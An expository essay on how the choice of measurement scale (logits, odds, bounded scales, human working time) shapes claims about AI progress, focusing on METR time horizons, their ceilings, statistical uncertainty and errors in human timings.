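An estimate of how far a system is above a benchmark's ceiling can support claims of different strength. The claim that system A is more able than system B requires only a ranking. The claim that A is further ahead of B than B is of C requires distances that can be compared, and the claim that A is twice as able as B also requires a point at which ability is zero.

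The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length or elapsed time, has a real zero, so one value can be double another.

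Answering most questions about the pace of AI progress requires at least an interval scale. For example, Ho and colleagues compared distances at two different parts of their scale when they found that yearly gains rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in 2024.

### The same answers on three scales

Suppose three systems follow the Rasch model and have abilities of 1, 2 and 3 logits. An analyst can replace each ability θ with exp(θ) and transform every item's difficulty the same way. For a system with new ability W and an item with new difficulty D, the chance of success is W/(W + D), which is the original formula rewritten in the new variables.

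The analyst could also use 10 × (1 − exp(−θ)), which squeezes high abilities together and never reaches 10. If v is ability and d is difficulty on this scale, the chance of success is (10 − d)/((10 − d) + (10 − v)).

| System | Logits | Odds scale | Bounded scale | Chance on an item of difficulty 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 27% |
| B | 2 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 50% |
| A | 3 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 73% |

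All three scales predict the same chance of success for every system on every item, so no amount of test data can favour one of them. Each scale puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C, but the relative sizes of the gaps differ. In logits, the two gaps are equal. On the odds scale, A's lead over B is 2.7 times B's lead over C, and on the bounded scale, A's lead over B is little more than a third of B's lead over C.

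Distances above a ceiling are especially sensitive to the choice of scale. A perfect score on the 50-item test puts an examinee above about 2.8 logits, with no upper limit. On the bounded scale, the same score puts the examinee between 9.4 and 10, which looks precise even though the evidence hasn't changed.

In 1975, the American psychometrician Frederic Lord explained in *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* that ability can be expressed on any order-preserving scale. He used this freedom to choose a scale that removed a correlation between the difficulty and discrimination of test items.

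### Achievement gaps that depend on the scale

Education researchers have argued about this for decades, because they want to know whether gaps between groups of pupils widen at school. Suppose one group moves from B's level to A's level in a year, while another moves from C's level to B's. The gap between the groups stays the same in logits, nearly triples on the odds scale and shrinks by almost two-thirds on the bounded scale.

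Rebecca Zwick discussed such problems in 1992, using examples from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of what pupils know. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang applied order-preserving transformations to reading scores from two American surveys. Plausible transformations reversed the gap's growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. They concluded that scaling decisions probably produced all of the apparent growth up to first grade.

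Dale Ballou raised the same objection to value-added estimates for teachers in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2009). Ballou doubted that item response theory guarantees an interval scale, and tried an alternative that uses only the order of pupils' scores, which noticeably changed the estimates for teachers. Ordinal methods like this are unaffected by any stretching of the scale, but they do not measure distance at all. An AI evaluator could use one by reporting how often one system succeeds where another fails.

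### The case for logits

Followers of Georg Rasch have a reason to prefer logits, which express a constant ratio of odds as a constant difference in ability. Under the Rasch model, a system one logit ahead of another has 2.7 times the other's odds of success on every item, easy or hard. Rasch called this property specific objectivity because the comparison doesn't depend on which items the examiner chose.

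A mathematical theory gives the argument more support. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that when two factors jointly produce outcomes, the order of the outcomes can be enough to fix an interval scale for both factors, if that order meets certain conditions. Roughly, the conditions require that if a given rise in ability offsets a given rise in difficulty among easy items, the corresponding trade-offs among hard items are consistent with it. Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer argued in 1979 that the Rasch model is a practical version of this theory, with ability and difficulty as the two factors.

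The odds scale in the table is a problem for this defence because it expresses the same regularity in the form of a constant ratio. A Rasch analyst also often has to remove items whose discrimination doesn't fit the model, so the resulting unit is specific to the remaining items.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell makes the deeper objection that psychometricians assume ability is a quantity without testing whether it is. People can rank things that have no measurable amounts. Michell also pointed out a paradox in the Rasch model. If every item worked like Baker's imaginary all-or-nothing item, a test could rank examinees perfectly but would give no information about the distances between them. The spacing in logits therefore comes from chance in people's answers, and a test with less chance would give a worse interval scale. Rasch's defenders can reply that variable performance is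 a real feature of people, but it's odd for a unit of ability to depend on it.

### Human time as an outside unit

A measure tied to something outside the test might avoid these problems. METR's time horizons are measured in human working time, which has a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 uses 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR timed them. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. According to METR (2026), each AI system typically makes eight attempts at each task, and METR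 marks each attempt as pass or fail. The time the AI system takes doesn't affect the mark.

For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the system's overall strength, and β is how much its log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. This model resembles the item response models in earlier sections, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success. The log-odds are zero at that length, so log₂ t = α/β.

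Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. The 50% horizon is then 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The system has a 65% chance of succeeding on tasks half that long and a 35% chance on tasks twice as long. Its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

Both horizons depend on the same two numbers. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that better results on very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon. If β fell to 0.5 while the 50% horizon stayed at 128 minutes, the 80% horizon would drop to 19 minutes, even if the system did no worse on short tasks.

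### The top of the task set

A time horizon has a ceiling, because a system that passed every task on every attempt would have no finite estimate. The best systems came close to this in early 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart. METR's estimate for systems released since 2023 was one doubling every 131 days, so the uncertainty about this one system equalled about 16 months of progress. The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because Opus 4.6 had few long tasks left to fail. According to Cotra, the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

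Adding hard tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, so the unit is least certain at the top of the scale, where the strongest systems are.

METR put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours, which is the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, so even the order of two neighbouring systems can look doubtful. The comparison is probably more reliable than the intervals suggest, because both systems attempted many of the same tasks and a task with a wrong human time affects both.

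The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task set, the estimated doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new set stretched the scale in the way Costa's audit found. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two versions share 155 tasks, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

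Extrapolating the trend is harder still. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their predictions were very different.

### Whether equal ratios mean equal progress

A time horizon is on a ratio scale, but that doesn't mean ability is. In minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 (320) to Opus 4.6 (about 720) is longer than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it is 1.2, less than a fifth of the 6.5 doublings between an early version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Both descriptions of task length are accurate, but deciding which step was the greater advance in ability requires choosing between them, just as with logits and odds.

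METR usually plots doublings, which would form an interval scale of AI ability if each doubling of human time made tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 using METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for all systems, that could rise more steeply in some places than in others. Their fuller version also let each task's difficulty differ from what its length would predict.

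The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for the AI systems than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted success on the rest. Their two models predicted more accurately than a straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of. The estimates changed most for six systems that METR's method had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates were outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves were almost the same for the strongest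 systems.

The flat stretch should remain flat under most changes of scale, because the success rates at its two ends hardly differ. The comparison between other stretches is less certain, because the spacing of Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale depends on the logistic curve.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability without converting it to human time. Once shifted and rescaled, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. In effect, METR's chart shows an ordinary Rasch ability scale with minutes marked along it. Human time makes the scale easier to read, but item response theory still determines much of its spacing.

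Results from repeated attempts at the same task bear on Michell's paradox. If the attempts were independent, METR's kind of model would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. For the most part, then, an AI system with a "50% chance" on two-hour tasks reliably solves about half of them and reliably fails the rest. The spacing of the scale reflects differences between tasks of the same length more than chance in the system's performance.

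### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) dropped that assumption. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 12-hour horizon at about 5 hours or about 28 hours.

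Accounting for failed human attempts also raised the AI systems' horizons, by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. If two engineers finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, averaging only the successful attempts gives a task length of two hours. The times of the two who gave up are censored, in the sense used in the earlier section on top scores, and the average leaves them out.

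Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratio between any two systems' horizons stays the same. Progress measured in doublings is therefore better established than the horizon of any one system.

METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR. Suppose the engineers who took eight hours on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the one-hour tasks. The second group would have needed 16 hours for the longest tasks. A system whose horizon appeared to grow from one hour to eight in a year, or three doublings, would have gained four doublings by the second group's standard, and its doubling time would be three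 months instead of four. This kind of error distorts the scale more towards the top.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on which success rate an analyst uses. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

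Such a large difference can arise because people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 for AI systems and by 0.4 for people. If an AI system's log-odds rise by 0.6 on every task, its 50% horizon doubles, but the task length at which it and people succeed equally often increases by 0.6/(0.6 − 0.4), or three doublings. If a later system's success rate fell no faster than people's, the two rates might never meet, and the horizon defined by that meeting point would be infinite. An infinite horizon would show that the system was more reliable than people at every length, but not by how much.

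### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a set of results on abilities that could speed up AI research. It uses a second statistical model, MCI, alongside time horizons. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

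The systems did worse at tasks that depend on judgement. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are a problem for using human time as a general unit. Designing an evaluation and fixing a program might each take a person a day, but an AI system that can usually fix the program may never manage to design the evaluation.

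Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time a task takes humans had little relation to AI success outside software. An earlier METR study tested understanding of videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Anyone reporting a horizon in hours therefore needs to state the kind of task it covers.

Open-ended tasks are also harder to mark. A program can check whether code works, but a person has to decide whether an evaluation is useful, so the pass mark depends on the judge. If judges raise their standards as AI systems improve, progress will look slower than it is.

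### Tasks that no human completes

The unit is weakest for tasks that no person has completed, which are the ones that matter most above the ceiling. The human time for such a task is either an estimate or a lower bound. If five engineers each give up after 40 hours, an evaluator knows only that they would have needed longer. Someone can estimate 200 hours by judging the task's parts, but the result then depends on judgement, as Shea's hand-drawn IQ curves do.

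For very long tasks, even an accurate completion time may be a poor measure of difficulty. Cotra points out that most of these tasks are collections of shorter ones, and compares them to a school arithmetic test with 100 questions of 30 seconds each. The test takes 50 minutes, but a pupil who can do one question can probably do most of them. In a one-hour debugging problem, however, each step depends on what the previous one revealed, so several people can't easily share the work.

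If large projects divided up perfectly, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size by splitting it into such tasks. Its time horizon would go from 80 hours to infinity with almost no change in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Even so, a given ratio of human completion times could represent a smaller and smaller difference in difficulty as tasks get longer.

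One of Cotra's colleagues proposed using the calendar time that a large team would need. Suppose a software project and a mathematical proof would each take one person a year. Ten people who can share the software work evenly would finish it in about five weeks, but if the proof depends on one long chain of thought, it may still take them most of a year. Team time distinguishes the two tasks, but it is far more expensive to measure and also gives no measurement when every team fails.

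Nguyen and Fithian think it would be hard to extend METR's benchmark beyond its present maximum of about 30 hours. Even if METR managed it, they see no reason why the nearly linear relation between log human time and difficulty should continue. Beyond one day, the curve could flatten again, making horizons rise rapidly, or steepen, making them stall while ability kept improving.

A unit that needs no human solver avoids some of this, but the bits in Hernández-Orallo's sequence test have a scale problem too, because they depend on the reference model. Replacing Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-8B multiplied the difficulty of the stars-and-tastes sequence by 1.8 and that of the months sequence by 2.3. If the replacement had changed only the size of the unit, both difficulties would have changed by the same factor.

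When people have tried a problem and failed, an evaluator can still report their recorded effort without converting it to a horizon. For example, the evaluator can write, "The system solved a problem on which five specialists spent 200 hours in total without success." This means the system did better than those specialists on that problem, but it doesn't establish how many hours a person would have needed, or whether any number would have been enough.
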